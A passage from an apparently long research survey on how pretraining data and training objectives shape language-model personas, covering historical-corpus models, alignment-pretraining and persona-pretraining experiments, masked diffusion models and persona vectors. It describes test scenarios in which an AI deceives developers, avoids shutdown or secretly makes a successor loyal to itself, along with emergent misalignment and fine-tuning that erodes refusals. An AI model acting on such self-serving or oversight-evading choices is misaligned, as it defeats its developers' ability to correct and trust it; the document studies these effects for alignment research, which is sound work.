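Historical text avoids the confound because people wrote it before language models existed. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

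A model trained only on text from before 1913 should be able to continue a text as an Edwardian clergyman or a suffragette, but its training data has no examples of a person looking back on the First World War. Post-training could easily make it write like a modern speaker, because developers usually fine-tune on recently written dialogues. Luo and colleagues therefore limited the responses in their instruction-tuning data to vocabulary from historical source documents.

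In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as composed before 1840. He then measured its loss on historical annals compiled after that date, relative to the loss of a modern reference model. This relative loss was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the same ratio was about 1.00.

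In a series of smaller models, adding later court records to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The predictions of models trained with and without these records diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. The change in data therefore changed what the models predicted, while the training objective stayed the same.

However, it's hard to keep later text out of the training data. Liu dated his first corpus by a common rule of thumb, but it turned out to contain almost nothing written after 1644 except some twentieth-century material. An audit of the replacement corpus still found later text that none of his tests on the model had revealed. If a simulated character seems to know about later events, the model may have been trained on mislabeled text.

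These tests measure knowledge of events, not whether the models can switch between authors. A period corpus still has many authors, so both accounts predict that a model trained on it will simulate personas. Researchers could measure author-switching directly by giving a model several pages by one nineteenth-century novelist and checking whether this lowers its loss on her next page more than on a page by someone else. The result would show how well a model distinguishes authors without help from modern synthetic text.

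### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests how text about AI affects an assistant, and measures conduct more directly. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining.

One model trained on the unchanged web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms or portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively. These documents made up about 9% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced them by repeating other documents. Two more models trained on the unchanged web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose harmful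 actions such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In the other set, the AI systems considered such actions but made good choices instead. The synthetic documents took many forms, including news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries.

The researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it would serve the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. Thousands of synthetic documents covered the scenario in each of 2,671 questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them.

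| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the results after identical post-training, when a prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

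The best comparison is between the two models with added documents. Both were trained on the same web text and about the same amount of synthetic text, so the main difference was how the AIs in the documents behaved. That difference changed the share of misaligned choices by 42 percentage points on the covered questions and 34 on the held-out ones. The held-out result matters more, because a model could do well on the covered questions by remembering documents about the same scenarios.

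The figures of 45% and 51% need more caution, since a model that chose at random would score 50%. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The model trained on unchanged web text favored one answer position most strongly, which may account for part of the gap between it and the filtered model. It also started from the checkpoint of an earlier project. The filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of stories about dangerous machines alone.

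Another model provides better evidence that text about misaligned AIs does harm. The misaligned documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of its training, after midtraining. It chose the misaligned action on 74% of the covered questions and 68% of the held-out ones, well above chance.

After post-training, a model that has read more about misaligned AIs doesn't always behave worse. The model that had read about them throughout pretraining ended up at 21%, better than the 34% of the model trained on unchanged web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. When they added the same kind of documents only late in training, the models ended up at about 42%, worse than the one trained on unchanged text.

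Most of the added documents describe what AIs do, so the models learned how a character behaves from descriptions of it. This fits the idea that a model told it is an AI predicts what such a character would do. The filtered model's answers to personality questions give some further support. They were closer to chance, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

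They also tried to create a new persona by adding 28,872 stories to the training data about a virtuous being whose name was a special token, then telling the model that it was this being. The model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged web text. But it had also trained on filtered data, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of misaligned choices, so the result is weak evidence that the stories created a new persona.

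The effects also seem fairly narrow. The added documents hardly changed the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Fiction about kind AI companions was much less effective than documents about high-stakes choices. The documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

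Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two written options is a simple test, and that their models were too weak for longer tasks in which an AI could carry out a deception. They trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning, which is now common at leading companies. In capability tests, the models trained with added text about well-behaved AIs scored 2 to 4 points lower on average.

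### A persona written into pretraining documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added short comments, written in the first person as the intended assistant, to ordinary web documents so that a model would learn the assistant's voice and values from the start of pretraining. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens.

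In the larger experiment, the researchers added comments to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. A classifier had flagged roughly half of this text as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of benign text. The classifier raised many false alarms. Another model checked 975 documents from the classifier's most severe category and judged 61% of them benign.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with access to a constitution of 35 articles, wrote the comments, which the researchers call reflections. One article rejects manipulation, for example, and another protects people's right to make their own decisions. The reflections average 53 tokens and often cite an article by number. They made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

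The procedure has three steps:

- A program picks a random point in a document, and Qwen writes a reflection on the text up to that point.
- The program inserts the reflection after a special token that marks the assistant. The model trains with ordinary next-token loss on the document and the reflection, but not on the marker, so it doesn't learn to produce the marker itself. The rest of the document can't draw on the reflection, so the original author's text continues as if nothing had interrupted it.
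- After pretraining, the model trains on 300,000 single-turn conversations in which Qwen rewrote the assistant's answers to follow the same constitution. The same marker introduces these answers. The researchers call this step persona binding, because it ties the assistant to the persona from pretraining.

The marker identifies the source, as the byline does in the "colour" example, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether pretraining data can supply a particular persona for post-training to use.

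The researchers compared models with the same post-training but different pretraining. Two models saw no reflections, and one of these also got no loss on the harmful documents, so it never learned to predict them. The other models saw reflections throughout pretraining, only at the end, or in both periods.

In one test, the models chose between actions in moral dilemmas that the training data did not target, such as whether an AI should report falsified results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The researchers counted how often each model chose an action they classed as risky, such as hiding the results. In another test, the models chose among four actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. The table shows the improvement in the models that saw reflections throughout pretraining.

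| Test and comparison model | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, compared with no reflections | about 2 points | about 18 points |
| Moral dilemmas, compared with reflections only at the end | about 4 points | about 19 points |
| Hard constitution questions, compared with reflections only at the end | about 7 points | about 14 points |

At the larger size, the models trained on reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. All the models trained on reflections were better at refusing harmful requests disguised by adversarial prompts, including those trained on reflections only at the end of pretraining.

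The benefit grew between the two experiments, but both the number of parameters and the amount of data increased, so the results don't show which mattered. Minder and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the models gave to the options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. It's unclear whether the models would act on the same values in a long task.

### How the persona reaches the assistant

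Ordinary moral judgment is enough to answer most of the constitution questions, so they are not a very specific test of the added persona. Another Qwen model chose the right action 94% of the time without seeing the constitution.

Minder and colleagues also ran a more specific test using the article numbers. They removed from post-training every conversation that cited a particular article, and repeated this separately for five articles. The model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited four of the five missing articles, and its average rate across all five was 21% of normal, while the model without reflections never cited any of them. Post-training had taught both models to cite articles, but only the model with reflections could have learned about the missing article from pretraining.

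This shows that the assistant can use what the persona wrote during pretraining, but it doesn't require the model to represent a person with values. The model could have learned only that, after the marker, a passage about manipulation is often followed by the number of the relevant article. In an earlier report on the project, Minder, Jiao and colleagues similarly say that the method changes the probabilities of what follows the marker, and that talk of personas is somewhat anthropomorphic.

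The model trained on reflections did better on the moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched the reflections in style and content. When post-training used the original answers to the same prompts, its advantage over the model without reflections largely disappeared. The model could presumably still produce the persona from the reflections, but post-training had linked the assistant to a different one.

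The two reports differ on how much the marker matters. In the earlier one, on the smaller model, using a different assistant marker in post-training removed the improvement in resistance to harmful requests. In the later one, matching the marker had only a small effect, and matching the answers mattered more.

In further experiments on the smaller model, Qwen wrote summaries of the documents or third-person comments instead of first-person reflections. The scores on the constitution questions were then close to those of the model without reflections, so the benefit of the reflections didn't come simply from adding more text by a capable model.

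This control doesn't remove the second-hand confound, however, because Qwen had already been trained on human text and gone through its own post-training before it wrote any reflections. Minder and colleagues found that their models' values correlated strongly with those of leading AI models. That correlation may partly reflect Qwen's own tendencies, passed on along with the constitution. Researchers could separate Qwen's influence from the constitution's by giving the same generator a constitution that ranks values differently and testing whether the trained models' rankings change to match.

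Further training weakened the refusals more than the added values. When the researchers trained the finished models on chemistry texts, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models with reflections throughout pretraining also did somewhat worse on the moral dilemmas, but still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

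### Early and late changes to the data

*Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* report different results for adding text only late in training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, post-trained models given no prompt describing the assistant's character made misaligned choices on 13% of the covered questions when they had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs throughout, and on 15% when that text appeared only in the final billion tokens. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding reflections only at the end of pretraining did not improve performance on the moral dilemmas.

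One possible reason is how closely the added text resembles the test. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about each covered scenario, so the models could learn the right choices quickly. The reflections comment on web pages, and the moral dilemmas are about AI systems in difficult positions, so a model has to generalize further. A model may learn how an AI behaves in familiar situations from late training alone, but may need longer to learn values that carry over to unfamiliar ones. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

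In both cases, though, the researchers changed how the assistant behaves by changing a small part of the pretraining data. A model can only adopt an assistant persona it has learned, and the data affect which personas it learns and which one it uses by default when told that it is an AI. This supports the data-based account of which persona a model adopts, since a model could learn either a kind assistant or a deceptive one and still predict text accurately.

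None of these experiments shows that the data are sufficient, because every model still learned by next-token prediction. The added text was also a tiny share of the training data, and the models learned their language, and presumably many other personas, from billions of tokens of ordinary web pages. These results don't show whether 2.7 billion tokens of reflections would produce a usable persona without the other 497 billion.

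One experiment on the smaller model comes closer to separating the text from the training signal. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and their reflections in the training data but computed no loss on the documents themselves. The model could still read each document before predicting the reflection. Its score on the constitution questions fell almost to that of the model without reflections, so having the text as context was not enough to get the full benefit. The objective was still next-token prediction, but on fewer tokens. Minder and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could train a model to fill in hidden tokens in the same annotated documents and give it the same tests.

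## Masked and diffusion language models trained on similar text

Researchers can test whether simulator-like behavior requires next-token prediction by training models on human-written text with a different objective. The best-developed alternatives train a model to fill in hidden words. These models still learn to give high probability to existing text, unlike AlphaZero, which was trained to win. They are therefore a better test of whether left-to-right order matters than of whether prediction does.

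### Filling in one sentence

Take the sentence "My favourite colour is grey", and treat each word as one token. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns from it in three steps:

- A program hides a fixed share of the tokens, often 15%, by replacing each with a special mask token. If it hides "colour", the model reads "My favourite ■ is grey".
- The model uses the words on both sides to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
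- The program computes the loss on the hidden token only. If the model gave "colour" a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit.

A masked diffusion language model does the same at every masking rate. For each training text, the program draws a rate t at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability t. At a rate of 0.4 it hides two of the five words on average, perhaps leaving "My ■ ■ is grey". Suppose the model gives "favourite" a probability of one half and "colour" one quarter. The losses are 1 bit and 2 bits, and the program divides their sum by 0.4, which gives 7.5 bits. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used this method to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. The loss is

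the average, over texts and masking rates, of (1/t) × the sum, over hidden tokens, of −log p(token given the visible text)

To generate text, the program places a row of masks after the prompt. The model predicts all the masked words at once, and the program keeps some predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats this until no masks are left. The first pass might keep only "is", and the second might add "My" and "grey". In principle the program should choose at random which words to keep, but Nie and colleagues also kept the ones the model was most confident about.

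### The loss on a whole sentence

Dividing by t relates this loss to the probability of the whole sentence. In an equivalent version, the program picks a number from one to five with equal probability, hides that many of the five words, and multiplies the average loss per hidden word by five. On average, this equals the loss on one word when all five are hidden, plus the loss on one word when four are hidden, and so on down to one, which is the average total loss from predicting the sentence one word at a time in a random order. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, accordingly describe masked diffusion as equivalent to autoregressive modeling in any order.

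A model can fill in a five-word sentence in 120 different orders, and an imperfect model may give the sentence a different probability in each. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were only two orders, and that the model gave the sentence a probability of 1/4 in one and 1/16 in the other. The losses are 2 bits and 4 bits, so the average loss is 3 bits. A program that chose between the two orders at random would write the sentence with a probability of 5/32, which is a loss of 2.68 bits. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss for the whole sentence. An ideal predictor gives the sentence the same probability in every order, so the bound is exact.

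BERT's fixed masking rate gives no such bound, and adding up its losses on single hidden tokens can give a badly wrong estimate of a text's probability. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, found that the masked model DeBERTa scored "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" as far more likely than "super", because the long word has nine tokens, each almost certain when the other eight are visible.

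### Inferring the author from both sides

Suppose that the equally common authors A and B now spell every word as they did "colour", with A choosing the British spelling 90% of the time and B 10%. Suppose also that the words of the sentence are given, and only the spelling of "favourite", "colour" and "grey" is uncertain. For a masked model given "My favourite ■ is grey", both visible spellings are evidence for A. The probability of A is then 0.99, and the probability of the British spelling in the gap is 0.89. A next-token predictor at the same place has only "My favourite" as context, so it gives the British spelling a probability of 0.82.

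Over the whole sentence, though, the two objectives reward inferring the author equally. A next-token predictor that infers the author has a total expected loss of 2.27 bits on the three spellings, compared with 3 bits for one that ignores the other spellings. Word order doesn't change either total, because the first is the joint entropy of the three spellings and the second is the sum of their separate entropies. Inferring the author therefore reduces the total loss by 0.73 bits under either objective. In next-token prediction the reduction always comes late in the text, while in masked diffusion any word can be easier to predict because of any other.

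BERT's objective also rewards inferring what kind of author wrote a text, but under narrower conditions. A model trained with 15% of tokens always hidden sees 850 tokens of a 1,000-token document, which is usually enough to identify the kind of author. It gets almost no training on predicting text from only the first line of a page, when many kinds of author are still possible. LLaDA's masking rate ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, so it is trained with both abundant and scarce context.

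A program can infer the author and still write inconsistently. Suppose it reveals "favourite" and "colour" in the same pass, while no other spelling is visible. It draws each spelling separately, so one is British and the other American half of the time, compared with 18% of the time in real text by A or B. Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that tokens a discrete diffusion model samples in the same step are independent given the tokens already visible. A model that writes a whole text in one step therefore cannot capture any correlation between its words. Revealing one word at a time avoids the problem.

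### What depends on left-to-right order

The core of the simulator claim depends on prediction in general. Under both masked diffusion and next-token prediction, the model with the lowest loss averages over the possible sources of a text and narrows them down as more of the text becomes visible. Such a model also assigns probabilities to whole documents, so a program can sample from it. Nie and colleagues similarly attribute language models' in-context learning and instruction-following to learning the distribution of text, and consider left-to-right prediction only one way to learn it.

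Janus's comparison with physics, in which a rule carries a text forward from its past, does depend on the order. In a masked diffusion model, the end of a text can influence the beginning. If a letter ends with a paediatrician's signature, the model can use the signature to fill in the advice above it, whereas a next-token model has to write the advice first. One could still call the partly masked text a state and each round of unmasking a step in its evolution, but these steps no longer follow the order in which the text is read.

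The order in which tokens are generated also affects which documents a limited model can write. Greenblatt describes documents that open with a hash of the random text that follows. A limited next-token predictor can't write them because it has to produce the hash before the text. A masked diffusion model could write them if the sampling program unmasked the random text first and the network could compute the hash.

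Writing out of order can cause its own kind of failure. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, describe cases in which LLaDA or another diffusion model, Dream, suddenly turned from the question to a coding tutorial or a mathematics problem. They trace this to the model unmasking a common token, such as a number or a programming keyword, at a later position and then writing text that led up to it. Annotators found this failure in 38% of LLaDA's broken outputs and 58% of Dream's. One could read it as source inference from bad evidence, since a stray keyword makes a tutorial the most likely kind of document and the model then completes it.

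### Learning from examples in BERT-style models

Samuel tested whether a masked model could learn a task from examples in the prompt, which many researchers had for several years assumed only next-token models could do. He used DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters from the same year as GPT-3, and made it generate text without further training. He added a mask to the end of the prompt, replaced it with the model's prediction, and repeated this for each new word. Two extra masks after the first kept the model from ending the sentence too soon.

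The table compares DeBERTa with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The translation figures are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, and the others are average percentages.

| Tasks | DeBERTa, no examples | DeBERTa, several examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 65.4 | 69.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Text completion | 70.2 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
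| Translation | 1.3 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 24.9 |
| Question answering | 31.4 | 36.3 | 34.4 | 40.3 |

DeBERTa improved with examples on all four groups of tasks, so in-context learning does not require next-token training. Its weakness at factual questions may come from the masked training objective. Samuel suggests that a masked model can often find a fact in the text around the gap, which makes storing the fact in its parameters less necessary. If this also applies to writers' styles, a masked model might be good at matching a style shown in its context but poor at reproducing one it saw only in training. Samuel did not test this.

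The two models' training also differed greatly in computation and data. DeBERTa's training used more than three times as much computation. Its corpus was 78 gigabytes of fairly clean English, while GPT-3's included 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages. The smaller, monolingual corpus probably explains part of DeBERTa's poor translation.

One of Samuel's informal tests comes closer to switching between sources. The prompt alternated between poor English sentences and corrected versions, so the model had to continue as the person correcting the mistakes rather than the one making them. Given "Janet broke Bill on the finger", DeBERTa wrote "Janet broke Bill's finger", while OPT, an open replication of GPT-3, copied the error. DeBERTa also changed "We think that Leslie likes ourselves" to "We think that we like ourselves". But a label before each sentence marked it as poor or corrected, so the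 model did not have to infer the role, and a handful of examples cannot show how reliable it was.

DeBERTa wrote all these answers from left to right. When Samuel tried an older method that repeatedly resamples words at different positions, the BLEU score for German-to-English translation with one example in the prompt fell from 23.7 to 2.6 at best. The output often repeated itself endlessly or was coherent only in short stretches. A model trained without next-token prediction can thus still need to generate from left to right to write coherent text.

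Later work has turned BERT-style models into chatbots. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent masked model, on ordinary instruction data using the masked diffusion loss, with no additional pretraining. On most benchmarks, the larger version beat both GPT-2 models they tested, but it did worse than a small Qwen model on knowledge questions. Masked pretraining can therefore support a conversational assistant, but it is unclear how much of that assistant comes from pretraining, because the fine-tuning data included responses written in the assistant's voice.

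### How LLaDA and Dream use a context

LLaDA is a better test than DeBERTa, because its objective trains it to generate whole texts and its data resemble those of ordinary language models. Nie and colleagues trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens of web text, code and other material. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 65.9% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.4% for the next-token model Llama 3 8B. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 49.8%, compared with 57.6% for Llama 3. These scores show that LLaDA learned a great deal from text without predicting it from left to right, but they don't measure whether it writes as different people.

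Piskorz and colleagues looked more closely at how diffusion models use context. Their prompts contained multiple-choice examples of an unstated rule, such as choosing the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade". The model had to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new question. This resembles inferring a source, since the rule is a hidden cause that the examples share. The researchers mixed 10 examples of this rule with 40 that followed a different rule about numbers.

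LLaDA and Dream did best when the relevant examples were next to the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the examples moved away. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question to other parts of the prompt, accuracy was again highest with the relevant examples near it. This was surprising because the models can read in both directions and their objective does not favor any order. Piskorz and colleagues suspect the cause is the factor 1/t in the loss, which gives more weight to predictions made when few tokens are hidden. In those cases, the neighboring words are usually enough to make the prediction.

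This suggests that a diffusion model simulating a persona may infer the writer mainly from the nearest paragraphs. Next-token models also favor recent text, so the difference would be one of degree. LLaDA's accuracy also fell as the researchers added masks after the question, even though they scored only the first mask. Dream lost just 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 extra masks. A model asked for a long continuation starts with hundreds of masks, which could interfere with its processing of the prompt. It could therefore fail to keep an author's voice even if it can recognize the author.

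### Features for style and a direction for refusal

In the experiments closest to persona research, researchers look inside diffusion models for properties of the text. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion models: LLaDA, Dream, and two models with 124 million parameters each, MDLM and SEDD. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features correspond to recognizable properties.

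The researchers found features in all four models that separated sports news from business news, positive film reviews from negative ones, and formal writing from informal. Changing these features during generation shifted the text toward the chosen property, so the models use them. Formality is the closest of the three to a trait of a writer, since a cheerful person can write a negative review and the same journalist can cover sports and business. But a model could recognize all three properties from the words in a passage without representing the person who wrote it.

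Diffusion models also let researchers see when each property takes shape during generation. In MDLM, topic formed well before sentiment. Half of the growth in the topic features had occurred after 2% of the generation process, compared with 23% for the sentiment features. In Dream, none of these features grew until the last quarter of the process. Zhou and colleagues think Dream inherited this pattern from the next-token model it started from.

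One of their comparisons bears directly on the effect of the training objective, because the two models, MDLM and SEDD, share an architecture and training data but use different diffusion losses. The features that separated formal from informal text carried 3.4 times as much total signal in SEDD as in MDLM. Sentiment features carried 2.1 times as much, and topic features were about equally strong in both. The two models' features also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. MDLM's features were closer to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are far larger but use the same kind of loss.

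Zhou and colleagues conclude that the objective shapes these features more than the architecture does. The evidence is weak, because only one of the four models had a different loss and even the higher similarities are low. Still, two diffusion models trained on the same text with different losses differed in how strongly they represented style. A next-token model and a diffusion model may therefore not represent authors equally well, even if both were trained on their writing.

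Steering also works on refusal, a trait of the assistant. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that refusal of harmful requests follows roughly a single direction in the activations of several masked diffusion models, including LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and that changing the activations along this direction strongly changes how the models behave. In a model trained on English and Chinese, the direction transferred between the two languages, but it did not transfer reliably to a next-token model. Because refusal normally comes from instruction tuning, the result supports the claim that diffusion models can represent an assistant's behavior in a simple way more than it supports the claim that masked pretraining produces a range of characters.

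A brief literature search found no direct test of role-play, personality traits or emergent misalignment in a diffusion language model, although methods for such tests exist. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, all trained by next-token prediction. Its 24 datasets come in pairs with the same subject and type of task, but one has harmful responses and the other has acceptable ones. Researchers could fine-tune LLaDA on the same pairs and then ask it unrelated questions. If it became harmful in general after training on the harmful responses but not the acceptable ones, emergent misalignment would not depend on next-token training.

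### Inherited weights and sequential decoding

LLaDA matters especially to this question because several other large diffusion models began as next-token models. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so any personas it can produce may be left over from Qwen's training. When Piskorz and colleagues varied the position of the question, Dream generally did better when the relevant examples were to the left of the gap it had to fill, as one would expect of a model first trained to predict text from left to right.

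In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) similarly converted two next-token models into diffusion models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Despite the name, neither was built from the original LLaDA. The researchers treated a next-token model as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token, raised the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained at that size, and then reduced it to around 32. They designed this procedure to preserve what the original model knew, so LLaDA2.0 is not an independent test of the diffusion objective. The finished models also write their blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block.

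The phrase "from scratch" needs checking, because *dLLM* uses it for small diffusion models that start from existing BERT or next-token weights. Dieleman mentions two recent releases from large companies, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion. Either could become useful evidence about personas, but only if its weights did not come from a next-token model. A clearer case is iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. It does much better than LLaDA on benchmarks, but the study includes no fully matched comparison with next-token models.

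Guo and Tan found that LLaDA mostly writes from left to right, although nothing in its objective requires it to. They attribute this partly to its rule of keeping the most confident predictions. The words right after the prompt have the most visible text beside them, so they are often the easiest to predict. Increasing the number of generation steps from 128 to 1,024 hardly changed the accuracy of LLaDA's long answers. Dream, which uses a different rule for choosing words, wrote in a less sequential order and improved with more steps.

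LLaDA writes nearly in sequence, and the model that writes out of sequence started from the weights of a next-token model. If LLaDA, whose weights are independent, turned out to imitate authors well, this would be good evidence that simulator-like behavior does not need next-token training. The behavior might still need left-to-right generation, because LLaDA might keep to one author only by building on what it has already written.

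Next-token models may also have influenced LLaDA's training data. Nie and colleagues filtered the pretraining text partly with language models, and chose the mixture of sources by training small next-token models on it. These steps affected which human texts LLaDA saw but did not add model-written text. LLaDA's assistant version, however, was also trained on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. If next-token models wrote some of those responses, LLaDA could have learned an existing assistant persona from them, so tests of personas should use the base model.

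The comparison with Llama 3 doesn't isolate the objective either, because Llama 3 trained on different text and on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as LLaDA. When Guo and Tan compared the two on factual questions, LLaDA answered 3.9% correctly and Llama 3 answered 10.3%. A model that has less medical knowledge will also imitate a doctor less convincingly, even if it correctly identifies the speaker as a doctor. Guo and Tan acknowledge that their pairs only approximate a controlled comparison.

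### A matched comparison

A decisive experiment would train two models from scratch on the same human-written corpus, with the same size and amount of computation. One would train to predict the next token, and the other would train with the masked diffusion loss. They would have nearly the same architecture, except that the diffusion model has to read in both directions. The researchers would then test both models on authors who do not appear in the corpus.

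The first test measures how well each model infers an author. Researchers could give the model ten pages by one writer, followed by a new page by the same writer with the last word missing, at a point where writers' word choices differ. They would then replace the first ten pages with ten by someone else on the same subject, and measure how much more probability the model gives the correct word when the earlier pages are by the same writer. With a single mask at the end, a diffusion model gives this probability directly, so researchers don't have to compare an exact loss with an upper bound, and no extra masks interfere with the prediction.

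Suppose the next-token model gives the correct word a probability of 0.30 after another writer's pages and 0.36 after pages by the text's own author, while the diffusion model gives it 0.20 and 0.26. The next-token model predicts better overall, but the author's pages raise the probability by 6 percentage points in both models, which a comparison of overall loss would not show.

The second measurement is whether each model can continue a text as its author would. Readers, or a classifier trained on other work by the same writers, could try to match each continuation to the right writer. Researchers often score generated text by how predictable it is to a next-token model, but Dieleman warns that this favors whatever that model is good at. He also notes that diffusion models make it easy to trade variety for quality when sampling. A setting that produces smooth text could erase the differences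 between authors, so researchers should compare the models at several settings. They should also have the diffusion model write one word at a time from left to right, and again in other orders. If it kept an author's voice only when writing from left to right, the order of generation would matter even though the model did not need left-to-right training.

Equal computation may not be a fair standard by itself. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood, although they dispute how far that estimate applies to practical tasks. If the diffusion model did worse on authors after equal computation, it might just have learned less overall. The researchers could train it for longer and compare the two models again once their general abilities match.

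If both models gained equally from knowing the author, next-token prediction would not be necessary for this part of simulator-like behavior. If the diffusion model gained much less even at equal ability, left-to-right training would be partly responsible. Neither result would separate the effect of prediction in general from the effect of the corpus. Separating them would require a second pair of models, trained on the same amount of text from a single source or very similar sources.

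Part of this experiment may already exist. In a scaling study, Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a next-token model with 1 billion parameters each, using the same data, architecture and settings. They also trained larger pairs on the same data, with slightly different sizes within each pair. The two kinds of model were competitive overall on six standard tasks. If the weights of both 1-billion-parameter models are available, other researchers could run the author tests on them without any new pretraining. The tests would need writing that was unpublished when the corpus was collected, to ensure that the models had not encountered the test authors. MDLM and SEDD are another matched pair, but neither learned by next-token prediction.

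A smaller version, using Andreas's invented encyclopedia, would cost very little. Researchers could train a small masked diffusion model on the encyclopedia's articles, mask different parts of each article, and test whether a probe can predict the author's type from the model's activations. They could then replace the model's representation of an A-type author with that of a B-type author and count how many generated articles switch from A-type to B-type.

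## Persona representations in models pretrained on web text

Studies of ordinary base models can show whether the models represent character traits, how early in training they do so, and how well they recognize an unnamed author. These studies can't separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of internet text, because the models are trained with both.

### Extracting a persona vector

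A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for instruction-tuned models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. For the trait they call evil, the procedure is as follows:

- The researchers write pairs of prompts about a man called Alex. One prompt describes him as someone who enjoys causing harm, and the other as a natural helper. Both end with the same unfinished situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.
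- The model continues each prompt. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the continuations from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the intended character and for coherence. The researchers keep those that score above 50 on both.
- A program averages the model's activations at one layer over the words of each continuation. It then subtracts the average for the helpful Alex from the average for the evil one, and the difference is the persona vector.

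If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for evil text and (1, 1) for helpful text, subtracting the second from the first would give the vector (2, 0). The subtraction largely cancels out what the two sets of continuations share, such as Alex's name and the wallet.

To test the vector, the researchers steer the model with it. They give the model new situations that don't describe Alex's character, and add the vector to the activations at every word the model writes. For most traits, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation at that layer. If the judge's evil score rises, the vector affects what the model writes.

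Steering a model in almost any direction might make it write strange text, so the researchers also tested random directions and vectors computed after shuffling the evil and helpful labels. These controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger at the same strength.

The prompts state what Alex is like, much as Allie's input states a chess player's rating. A persona vector is therefore evidence that a model represents a trait and can use it when writing. It doesn't show that the model would infer the trait from a page written by a malicious author.

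### Four traits during the training of OLMo-3

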